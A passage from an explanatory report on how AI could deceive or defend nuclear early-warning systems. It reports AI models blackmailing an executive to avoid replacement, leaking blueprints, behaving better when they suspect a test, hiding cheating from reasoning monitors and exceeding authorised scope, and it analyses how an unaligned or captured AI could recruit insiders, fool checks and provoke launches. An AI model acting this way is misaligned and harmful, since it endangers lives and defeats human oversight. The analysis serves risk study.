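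Under the two-person rule, a separate safeguard, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or launch codes, and each person must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Warning centres apply the same principle by having several people on a shift and several centres assessing the same attack. An AI would therefore need more than one insider, and each attempt to recruit one risks exposure. As an invented example, suppose that of every 100 people approached, two would accept, 30 would report it and the rest would do nothing. The chance of recruiting one person before anyone reported the approach would be about 6 per cent, and the chance of recruiting two would be about 0.4 per cent. The AI's chances would be higher if the first request looked harmless, as it did to Schultz.

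Rotating shifts make insiders harder to use. If five crews take turns at each of two command centres, and an AI has recruited one person at each, both would be on duty together only 4 per cent of the time. That would rule out most surprise attacks but not one timed for a crisis, because in a week-long crisis the two would be on duty together for nearly seven hours on average.

Staff generally have to leave their phones outside secure rooms, so an AI could not talk to them during a shift, but it could reach them at home. In 2022 David Slater, a civilian employee at STRATCOM with a top-secret clearance, attended briefings on the war in Ukraine and sent secrets from them to someone on a dating website who claimed to be a Ukrainian woman. He pleaded guilty in 2025. His correspondent needed only text messages and an invented identity, both of which AI systems can now produce easily.

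### Would an AI try blackmail?

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes 2025 experiments that tested whether 16 AI models from several companies would blackmail people on their own initiative. Each model managed email at a fictional company and had a goal, such as serving American interests. It then read emails saying that the company was changing direction and that an executive planned to replace the model that day. Other emails revealed that the executive was having an affair.

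Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and the older GPT-4o in 15 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick did so only after the researchers changed the prompt slightly. None of the models misbehaved when they faced no threat and no conflict over goals. Direct instructions not to blackmail anyone often failed to stop them.

The experiments tested whether models would attempt blackmail. The researchers put the secret in the model's inbox and made blackmail look like the only option, for example by implying that the rest of the board was out of reach. No real person was threatened, so the results don't show how often a victim would give in. Anthropic knew of no real cases at the time.

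Anthropic later reported that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never blackmailed anyone in tests of this kind. However, the model's output sometimes described the scenario as a probable test. In the 2025 experiments, a Claude model misbehaved less when its output described the scenario as a test than when it described the scenario as real. A low rate of blackmail in tests may therefore understate what a model would do elsewhere.

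In another of the 2025 experiments, some models with access to a military contractor's blueprints leaked them to a competitor. If contractors give AI agents access to their email and files, an unaligned agent could collect much of the information a bribed employee would sell.

An AI could also pressure people without knowing any secrets. In a UK test in 2026, an AI agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. The same tactic has worked in real life, apparently without AI, against XZ Utils, a free program that many computers use to compress files. Several accounts, probably fake, complained that work on the program was slow. The tired maintainer eventually gave more control to a helpful volunteer, who added a hidden way in. An engineer discovered it in March 2024 because logins were taking half a second too long. A nuclear warning network has paid staff and slower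 procedures, but its suppliers may use software that one overworked person maintains.

### Who is easiest to deceive?

A deceiver would look for someone who is easy to reach and can do a lot alone. The table compares the main American candidates.

| Target | How an outsider could reach them | What one of them could do alone | Who might stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning crew member on shift | Almost only through the warning network itself | Give a false assessment from one command centre | Colleagues, other centres, direct sensor data |
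| Intelligence analyst | Through public sources, databases and AI tools | Circulate a report that makes an attack seem likely | Other analysts, if they check in time |
| Senior officer or adviser | By phone or message when off duty | Influence the advice a president hears | Other people on the call |
| President | Through news, social media, calls and advisers | Order the use of nuclear weapons | Advisers could object, but nobody could overrule a legal order |

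Warning crews are the hardest to reach and could do little alone. Analysts are easier to mislead because their job is to collect information from outside. There are also many of them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the US Air Force alone owns over 100 separate NC3 systems, and a "staggering number" of other networks and sensors feed or could feed into the nuclear enterprise. Many of the people who work on those feeds need a security clearance but do not go through the special screening for nuclear duty.

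In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst's mistake prompted the US military to act on a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described the case for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The analyst, who worked at Special Operations Command, had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which looked like any other.

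According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the report more closely and found the error. CNN relied on four unnamed sources, could not establish what the ship was really carrying, and received no comment from the Pentagon.

Nobody had tried to deceive the analyst, and officials probably had more time to check than a missile warning would allow. But a deceiver could cause the same mistake on purpose by planting false public information for a chatbot to find. Intelligence experts quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* noted that the US government has no single standard for verifying what such tools produce. Biddle (2026) complains in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the public worries about rogue AI while ignoring how armed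 forces use ordinary AI. The two dangers overlap because an unaligned AI would benefit from the same careless checking.

### Leaders with phones

Leaders are easier to reach than warning crews and have far more power. Dumbacher (2025), in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Foreign Affairs), argues that a deepfake, a convincing but fabricated video, image or recording, could persuade a leader that an attack had begun. President Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. Dumbacher fears that a leader who had just watched one might mistake a Russian missile test for an attack, or a Chinese exercise for a strike on American allies.

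Deepfakes could also interfere with the checks on a warning. Dumbacher explains that after an alarm, officials would look for confirmation in secret and public sources, including foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news. If a deceiver had planted false reports in these sources, the officials would find what looked like independent evidence for a false alarm.

Her real examples are less dramatic. A deepfake in 2022 showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, and he quickly answered with a real video. Another in 2023 showed Vladimir Putin announcing a full mobilisation. Both deepfakes spread widely, but neither is known to have led a government to use force. They show how easily fakes reach the public, but they are weak evidence of how a president would react during a call with officers.

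A false news story from 2016 is more direct evidence about leaders. It led Pakistan's defence minister to remind Israel that his country had nuclear weapons. The story, on a website called AWD News, attributed a threat against Pakistan to an Israeli defence minister who had left office seven months earlier, so a quick search would have exposed it. The Israeli defence ministry called the story fictitious, and the matter ended there. The fake was crude and needed no AI, yet it led a senior official to make a nuclear threat in public. The Pakistani minister could not have ordered a launch alone, since a committee makes that decision.

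People trying to deceive leaders can also contact them directly. In 2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. US officials described the attempts as unsuccessful and not very sophisticated. A better imitation might fool someone, but it would not give the caller access to the secure lines officers use to discuss a missile warning.

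Governments have deceived each other about nuclear matters too. In October 2022 Russia's defence minister phoned his Western counterparts and claimed that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) summarises an article by Polina Sinovets, who argues that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation in this campaign and that it risked a war between NATO and Russia. Washington, London and Paris rejected the claim almost at once. International inspectors later found no sign of such a bomb, but they had days to look, which a missile warning does not allow.

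A deepfake alone would probably not lead a president to retaliate, because a false video cannot make missiles appear on a radar. It would mainly make an attack seem more likely before any sensor reading arrived, which in the earlier Bayesian example mattered more than a second sensor. A faked video followed by an ambiguous sensor reading would be more dangerous than either alone.

A leader convinced that an enemy was about to attack might also strike first, without waiting for a sensor to confirm it. American officers could point out that their sensors showed no attack, but it is uncertain whether they would treat the order to strike as illegal and refuse it.

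Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that AI could have similar effects without anyone planning them, by overwhelming leaders with information in a crisis and amplifying the blind spots in their thinking. A deceiver could exploit this overload, because a busy leader has less time to check each claim.

### Johnson's three scenarios

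In his article for the Modern War Institute, Johnson describes three fictional ways deception could start a war. The first, which he calls a false-flag operation, is a version of his double-sided attack. A non-state group manipulates data or floods social media. One of the two states blames the other, expects an attack and strikes first.

In the second, tension between two states is already high. A third party spreads false satellite images and location data suggesting that one state is moving its mobile nuclear missiles. The other state cannot tell whether the information is true, its generals press for action, and it attacks.

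In the third scenario, a government hires hackers to make a deepfake video of a rival's commanders planning a first strike against another country. The hackers leak the video into that country's AI-assisted intelligence system. The country attacks the rival, which escalates because it fears losing its own weapons.

The second scenario is most believable for India and Pakistan, because both have mobile missiles and neither has as many satellites as the United States for checking a false image. It is less believable for the United States, which could compare the images with its own. Johnson accepts that the scenario might end differently if software exposed the fake or the accused state reassured its rival privately.

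The weakest step in all three scenarios is the last, where a government starts a war soon after believing a false claim. Governments have often believed the worst about each other without starting a war. In the third scenario, a country's leaders would have to stake its survival on one leaked video. They would probably first look for other signs of an attack, such as bombers leaving their bases or submarines going to sea. But they might find some of those signs if the deception had also frightened the rival.

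### How persuasive is AI?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of AI against skilled human persuaders, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments involved 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

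| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

None of the 275 people tested as persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to a charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years.

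The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

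An AI could make little use of this advantage during a missile warning. The typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes, twice as long as a president would have, by Blair's estimate, to question the officers and decide. The AI would do better against an analyst or adviser it could talk to for weeks, but the effect would fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A deceiver would have to keep in touch or act soon after the conversation.

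The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers about politics, and they had little to lose by changing their minds. Moving someone 14 points on a policy question is much easier than persuading an officer to break a rule. The AI's lead over human persuaders was a little smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0). Warning crews know their sensors very well, but they may be no better than anyone else at telling whether a video of a foreign leader is genuine.

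A NATO exercise in late 2025 came closer to testing the people who would judge a warning. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* describes how experienced military planners worked through a fictional war under time pressure. A company called Reality Defender mixed a fake news video in with the planners' accurate situation reports. The planners repeatedly ignored the accurate reports and ordered an attack because of the video.

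The account comes from Reality Defender, which sells software for detecting deepfakes. It does not include how many planners took part or how many were fooled, and it mentions no comparison group that never saw the video. Even if the account is accurate, the planners may have taken more risks than they would in reality, because they were deciding whether to attack an imaginary region in a game. They also had no rule like dual phenomenology setting what evidence they needed before acting.

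No published experiment appears to have tested trained warning staff who must follow a procedure and have only minutes to act. Researchers could show some real crews false news of a crisis, then put all the crews in a simulator where the sensors disagree. The important measurement would be how often crews who had seen the false news dismissed the sensor that showed nothing. Armed forces may have run such exercises in secret.

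## What could an aligned AI do to defend nuclear systems, and what access would it need?

An aligned AI could help defend a warning system by searching copies of the software for flaws, watching network traffic, checking sensor data for tampering, advising crews during an alarm, or blocking a warning on its own authority. The table lists these jobs in order of the access they need.

| Job | Access it needs | Attack it counters | Main gain | Harm if the AI is wrong or an attacker captures it |
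|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching software | Copies of the code on a separate computer | Break-ins, tampered updates | Covers far more code than people can | Bad repairs, or a list of flaws for the attacker |
| Watching the network | A live copy of the traffic | Intruders preparing an attack | Never stops watching | Mistaken reports of intruders, or silence about real ones |
| Checking sensors | Raw satellite and radar readings | False attack pictures, faulty sensors | Compares every reading within seconds | Crews trust a bad sensor or distrust a good one |
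| Advising crews | All of the above, intelligence reports and the crews' screens | Deception through several sources at once | Connects the evidence in the first minutes | Crews accept a wrong judgement |
| Blocking a warning | Control over what commanders see | A false warning that crews believe | Works even if crews ignore good advice | A real attack goes unreported |

An AI would need the deepest access for the jobs that help most in the last minutes before a launch decision, and attackers would most like to gain that same access. If an attacker took control of an AI that only searched software for flaws, the AI might hide one, but an AI adviser under an attacker's control could help convince a president that a false attack was real.

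### Searching copies of the software

Engineers can copy a program to an isolated computer, let an AI search it for flaws, and install only the repairs they have checked themselves, so the AI never has access to the live network. There is also more public evidence for this use of AI than for any of the others.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an older Anthropic model had helped it find two versions earlier.

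Repairs were much slower where the finder did not own the code. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers had fixed 75 by late May, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies using another Anthropic model on their own code repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A defence ministry is more like those companies, since it can order its engineers and contractors to make repairs.

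*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, found it suspicious that so few flaws had been patched and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. It also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If that is right, both defenders and attackers can do this work with ordinary models.

The AI's mistakes would mostly waste time. When security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of the serious flaws that Mythos had reported in open-source software, about 9 per cent were not real. A captured AI would do more harm, because it could leave out the flaw its captor meant to use or propose a repair that added a new one. But engineers would have months to compare its work with another tool's.

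### Watching the network and the sensors

An AI that monitors network traffic could catch an intruder during the long preparation for a false warning. Human defenders often missed the intruders in GAO's tests. Nuclear forces already let outside specialists look at their networks. In January 2022, US Cyber Command sent a team to Guam to work on the security of a missile submarine and an aircraft that relays orders (The Watch, 2022). An AI could keep monitoring the networks after such a team leaves.

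If an AI receives a copy of the traffic through a one-way device, it can't change anything on the network, even if an attacker captures the AI. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, describes a more ambitious arrangement in which AI tools detect jamming or a cyberattack and reroute communications faster than people could. That requires control over the network, which an attacker who captured the tools could use to cut the links the tools were meant to protect.

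Even a correct report could be dangerous in a crisis. An AI that examined everything might uncover a years-old spying operation, and commanders might mistake it for the start of an attack. Searching thoroughly in calm times would be much safer.

To check sensors, an AI would need the raw readings as well as the processed picture that crews see. Agahi explains that an AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, and look for patterns that suggest a faulty sensor. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks.

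Such checks work best against false data that enters between the sensor and the screen, as happened in June 1980. They work less well if the attacker controls the sensor, because the raw readings would then be false too. An AI might also dismiss a real missile of a type it had never seen.

### Advising crews or overruling them

An AI adviser would combine all this evidence during the alarm. It might point out that three apparently separate reports had passed through the same computer, or that the only sensor that showed no attack was working properly. A tired crew could easily miss either fact in the four minutes it has to report its confidence in the warning.

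Crews might also accept the adviser's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, notes that US Patriot air-defence systems shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were in the loop. She also warns that an AI trained on other kinds of crisis may misread the signals in a nuclear one.

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that existing launch-detection software follows fixed rules and that nuclear planners have preferred systems whose reasoning they can predict and verify. An AI that weighed politics, intelligence and sensor data together would probably be much harder to verify.

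Letting the AI block a warning would save little time, because a crew can read its advice in seconds. It would help mainly when the AI was right and the crew ignored it. But one error could hide a real attack from the president, and a rival that believed it could take control of the AI might think a surprise attack would work.

A less drastic power would let the AI delay a warning until another officer had checked it. Hays points out that designers made the electronic locks on US nuclear weapons slow the process down to leave time for human oversight. But a two-minute delay uses up far more of the available time when a missile will land in seven minutes than when it will land in 30.

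### A spoofed launch during a crisis

Suppose that, during a crisis between the United States and Russia, a third party makes 200 fake Russian missiles appear on American screens. The attacker has spent a year tampering with the computers that process satellite and radar data, so both seem to show the same attack.

An AI with access only to copies of the software might have prevented the alarm months earlier by finding the flaw the intruder used, but it could do nothing once the false missile tracks appeared. An AI monitoring the network might have noticed the intruder during that year, or might report during the alarm that the tracks had started in a processing computer rather than at a radar site. An AI with access to the raw sensor readings could report within seconds that the satellites had recorded no rocket exhaust.

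How much that report should change officers' minds depends on the AI's reliability. In the earlier crisis example, a manipulator staged a double alarm on one crisis occasion in 100, and a double alarm then had a 48 per cent chance of being real. Suppose an AI detects tampering in 90 per cent of staged alarms and wrongly reports it in 2 per cent of real attacks.

| What officers know about a double alarm | Chance that the attack is real |
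|---|---|
| There is no AI check | 48% |
| The AI reports tampering | 2% |
| The AI reports no tampering | 90% |
| The AI reports no tampering, but there is a 10% chance that anyone staging the alarm controls it | 82% |
| The AI reports no tampering, but anyone staging the alarm certainly controls it | 47% |

If the AI detects the tampering, almost everyone would stand down. But an alarm is more convincing when the AI reports no tampering. A president who would launch if 80 per cent sure that an attack was real would wait if there were no AI, but would launch if the AI reported no tampering. An attacker who captured the AI could therefore deceive that president into launching with a staged alarm that would otherwise have failed. Even an uncaptured AI would miss one staged alarm in ten, and those alarms would also lead that president to launch.

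Commanders could adopt a rule that an AI's report of tampering should lower their confidence in an alarm, but the absence of a report should never raise it. A captured AI could then not make a false alarm more convincing by staying silent. It could still discredit a real warning by falsely reporting tampering, but that is a smaller danger for a country whose submarines can retaliate later. A frightened crew might also find the rule hard to follow.

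If the AI could block warnings by itself, it would stop 90 per cent of staged double alarms and one in 50 real ones. The third party in this example would capture the AI to let the false alarm through, while a state planning a first strike would capture it to block the real one.

### Do defenders have a lasting advantage?

The defenders of a secret warning program own it, so they already have its code, which an outsider would first have to steal. This matters because tools such as Mythos are designed for deep analysis of a program's code, according to Daniel Bechenea, a security manager quoted in ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*. The defenders can also build a replica of the system and attack it repeatedly, whereas an attacker cannot rehearse on the real one.

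This advantage is weaker for the commercial software inside military systems, which attackers can also buy and study. On ordinary networks, attackers are getting faster and defenders slower. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* cites industry reports that the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to under seven in 2025. The median time organisations took to finish installing a patch recently rose from 32 days to 43. In October 2026 a researcher using AI found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. A cloud company detected an attempt to exploit them four days before the official patch was released.

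Repairing faster has its own risks, so some of the slowness in repairing nuclear systems is sensible. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Around the same time, outages hit the US National Security Agency, the Federal Aviation Administration and several large companies, which suggested that rushed repairs were breaking systems. A bad repair to a warning system could blind a sensor or create a false alarm like the one a software test caused in November 1979.

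FIRST, an international association of security teams, expected about 66,000 disclosures of software flaws this year but found that the share needing fast action was small and steady, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The main shortage was of people to verify and repair flaws. That shortage is worse for a nuclear network because its engineers need security clearances and can't send secret code to an AI company's ordinary servers. They would need a copy of the model inside a classified network, and that copy might be older than the model an attacker was using.

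Approval is also slow. Systems such as the main US infrared warning satellites go through rigorous certification to show that they will behave exactly as intended. Hays warns that the armed forces are deploying networks of many smaller satellites faster than officials can decide how to certify them. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study of non-nuclear command systems, found that old equipment, slow procurement and data that organisations do not share can cancel the benefits of new technology.

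The law also restricts defenders more than attackers. otto.barten and Martin point out that a hostile AI could spread to hacked servers and hire people with stolen money. A security company's AI would have few rights outside its clients' computers. An army's AI could act abroad, but another state might treat that as an act of war. These limits matter more for tracing an attack through foreign servers during a crisis than for guarding a country's own warning network. But defenders can openly seek public money, staff and help from the authorities, while a hostile AI usually has to hide.

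People's caution about strong AI may be the hardest obstacle for a defensive AI to overcome. Byrnes (2022) argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful, well-behaved AIs might fail to stop dangerous ones, partly because people would not trust them enough. He was writing about systems far more capable than today's, but the problem already applies to an AI near nuclear command.

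Governments could buy and repair software faster if they chose to, but the caution and the legal limits will probably remain. Defenders have the greatest advantage in the months before an attack, when they can search their own code without hurrying. They have less of an advantage during the alarm itself, because the attacker has chosen when it happens.

### Would better data give leaders more time?

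Hays argues that clearer and more certain warning data would give more decision-makers more time to confer. Messmer also thinks AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on nuclear arms control, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex", except in the decision to use the weapons.

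The gain would be modest in a real attack, because AI cannot slow a missile. If it let crews report three minutes sooner, and every later step moved up by the same amount, a president on Blair's timeline would have about ten minutes to decide instead of seven. The radars would still detect nothing until minute ten at the earliest. The gain could be larger in a false alarm. NORAD took eight minutes to dismiss the one in November 1979, and an AI comparing the screens with the raw sensor data might have dismissed it in one minute.

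Critics reply that armed forces would use the extra speed to act sooner. STRATCOM told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate" human decisions. Its commander, Admiral Richard Correll, warned in August 2026 that AI might also help adversaries speed up cyberattacks and targeting, leaving less time to decide, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*. The main concern in The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* is "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop missiles before they leave the ground. AI that predicts a launch could make a pre-emptive strike more tempting.

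The two sides are partly talking about different data. A leader has more reason to wait if an AI is checking whether a reported launch is real, but a prediction of a launch that hasn't happened gives a leader a reason to strike first, on evidence that no radar can confirm. An AI limited to checking launches that sensors had already reported would keep most of the benefit the optimists describe without adding that reason to strike first.

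## Can an AI be shown to be trustworthy enough for nuclear duty?

In the example of an AI that checks alarms for tampering, the AI detected 90 per cent of staged alarms and wrongly reported tampering in 2 per cent of real attacks. These figures were assumptions, and someone would have to show that such figures were true before officers relied on them. Evidence, gathered before use, that a system will behave as required is called assurance. Warhead designers have had to provide it for decades, and their standard is very high.

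### One in a billion

Before a US warhead receives its arming signals, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. The Pentagon official Carl Walske set both limits in 1968, and the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* lists them. No comparable limit is publicly known for the chance of a launch on a false warning. The department's *DoDM 3150.02* (2014) requires measures to prevent inadvertent launches but gives no number.

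Such limits are hard to demonstrate by testing. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance is 5 per cent, a tester who has seen no failures can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p. This takes about 3/p trials, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number to about 4.7 million.

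The last column of the table shows how long it would take to collect the trials from real events. It is based on the 147 conferences, roughly 98 a year, that American command posts held in 1979 and early 1980 about detections that might have threatened North America.

| Claim about the AI | Failure-free trials needed | Time needed at 98 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong less than 10% of the time | 30 | 4 months |
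| Wrong less than 2% of the time | 150 | 18 months |
| Wrong less than once in 1,000 | 3,000 | 31 years |
| Wrong less than once in a million | 3 million | 31,000 years |
| Wrong less than once in a billion | 3 billion | 31 million years |

An AI adviser would not have to meet the warhead standard by itself, because crews and other sensors would still check its work. An AI that could block a warning would have to come much closer to meeting it. But none of the 147 cases was an attack, so a perfect record on them would show only that the AI rarely mistakes a harmless event for an attack. There are no real attacks to test it on, so there is no evidence of how often it would miss one.

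A computer running one simulated attack a second could complete three million in about five weeks. But the rule of three also requires the trials to be independent and realistic. If the three million were variations on 300 basic situations, and the AI handled every variation of a situation in the same way, they would count as only 300 trials and would support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 100. And if there were a 1 per cent chance that the simulator omitted something that would make the AI fail in one real crisis out of ten, that alone would add a one-in-1,000 risk of failure, a thousand times the one-in-a-million limit.

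### How warhead designers got round the problem

Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, describes how engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, where he works, ran into the same shortage of data. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. The break-up and the fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, leaving only a low-voltage switch to prevent a detonation. In the late 1960s Sandia's safety engineers concluded that too few weapons had been in accidents for anyone to calculate the odds of a detonation in the next one.

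Engineers changed the design so that they could argue from physics as well as from test results. A barrier now keeps electrical energy away from the parts needed for a detonation. The only way through is a "strong link", a switch that passes energy only after it receives one complex pattern of pulses and locks permanently if it receives a wrong one. A "weak link", which the bomb needs to work, fails in a fire before the barrier does. If two such safety systems each fail once in 1,000 accidents, and nothing makes them fail together, both fail once in a million. Testing each to one in 1,000 takes about 6,000 trials altogether, instead of the three million needed to test directly for one in a million. Weaver warns that the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and that independence is harder to achieve in more complex designs.

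Very little of this carries over to an AI. A burnt warhead can fail safely, since a bomb that no longer works cannot explode. A warning AI has no safe way to fail, because missing an attack and raising a false alarm are both dangerous. The warhead limits also concern accidents. Designers choose the strong link's pattern so that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to reproduce it, whereas an attacker would search deliberately for an input that made an AI fail.

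Warheads also change slowly enough that evidence about them stays useful. In 1990, more than 20 years after Sandia's engineers proposed the new design, only half the US stockpile had it. AI companies replace their models within months, and test results for one version may not hold for the next.

### Models that behave differently under test

An AI model may behave differently in a test than in real use if something in its input distinguishes the two, whereas a nuclear weapon's weak link melts at the same temperature in a laboratory as in a burning aircraft.

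Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train two models, o3 and o4-mini, to apply written rules against covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information relevant to a task (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

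However, after this training the models' written reasoning also mentioned more often that the situation might be a test. The researchers then varied how strongly the reasoning treated the situation as a test. The more strongly it did so, the less often the models took covert actions. The researchers could not rule out that greater test awareness explained part of the improvement. Ordinary training to make models more capable also increased test awareness, so the problem may grow as models improve.

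This problem had worsened by February 2026, when Apollo tested early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's published safety assessment, Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think the results revealed much about whether the model was aligned.

Many test scenarios are artificial, and a model that says so is correct, so mentioning a test does not prove deception. But test awareness undermines the rule of three, because trials are not realistic if the model can tell them from real use. Suppose one candidate AI in 100 had a hidden aim and behaved perfectly whenever it was tested. Even after a candidate passed three million trials, the chance that it had a hidden aim would still be one in 100.

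Replaying recorded sensor data would make tests of a narrow sensor checker much harder to distinguish from real use, but only for harmless events. An adviser that also read the news and intelligence reports would be harder to test this way, because testers would have to invent a whole crisis.

Another safeguard is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Researchers call a model monitorable if a person or another program can detect misbehaviour from this text. In an experiment OpenAI published in 2025, a model penalised for writing about cheating stopped mentioning it but continued to cheat. OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in 2026. A crew could not rely on an adviser's written reasoning to show accurately how it reached its conclusion.

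Some failures do show up in tests. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). But staying within scope is the first thing a command centre would require of an AI with access to its network, and one of the world's leading developers could not yet make its newest model do so reliably.

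### What simulated crises have found

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they handle a crisis. In an early experiment, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a model play eight nations for 14 simulated days (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three starting situations.

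All five models, now obsolete, escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and none reduced tensions significantly over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in at most about 0.2 per cent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm used them in about 7 per cent of its actions, once with the justification "We have it! Let's use it."

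Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, replied that users could easily control this behaviour. They repeated part of the experiment with one small model, Mistral 7B. Reducing the randomness of its answers almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking it to consider ways of calming the crisis cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. They concluded that calls to restrict such models were premature. The result is good news for careful users, but it also means that fewer than 50 words in a prompt of about 1,800 can greatly change a model's behaviour, so someone who could alter those words might make it escalate more.

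Payne (2026) tested newer models in a more demanding game in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. Each turn, both players said what they would do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had said. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

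At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that a simulated accident raised to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

A missile warning always has a deadline, so the most relevant result is how differently GPT-5.2 played in games with and without one. Without a deadline, it was restrained, used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of cases and lost every game against the other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its games. Payne could not fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Even so, a tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have judged GPT-5.2 much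 safer than it turned out to be.

The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), put single questions to eight models, using 151 scenarios written by specialists, 76 of which concerned escalation. It varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. They recommended actual use in fewer than 2 per cent.

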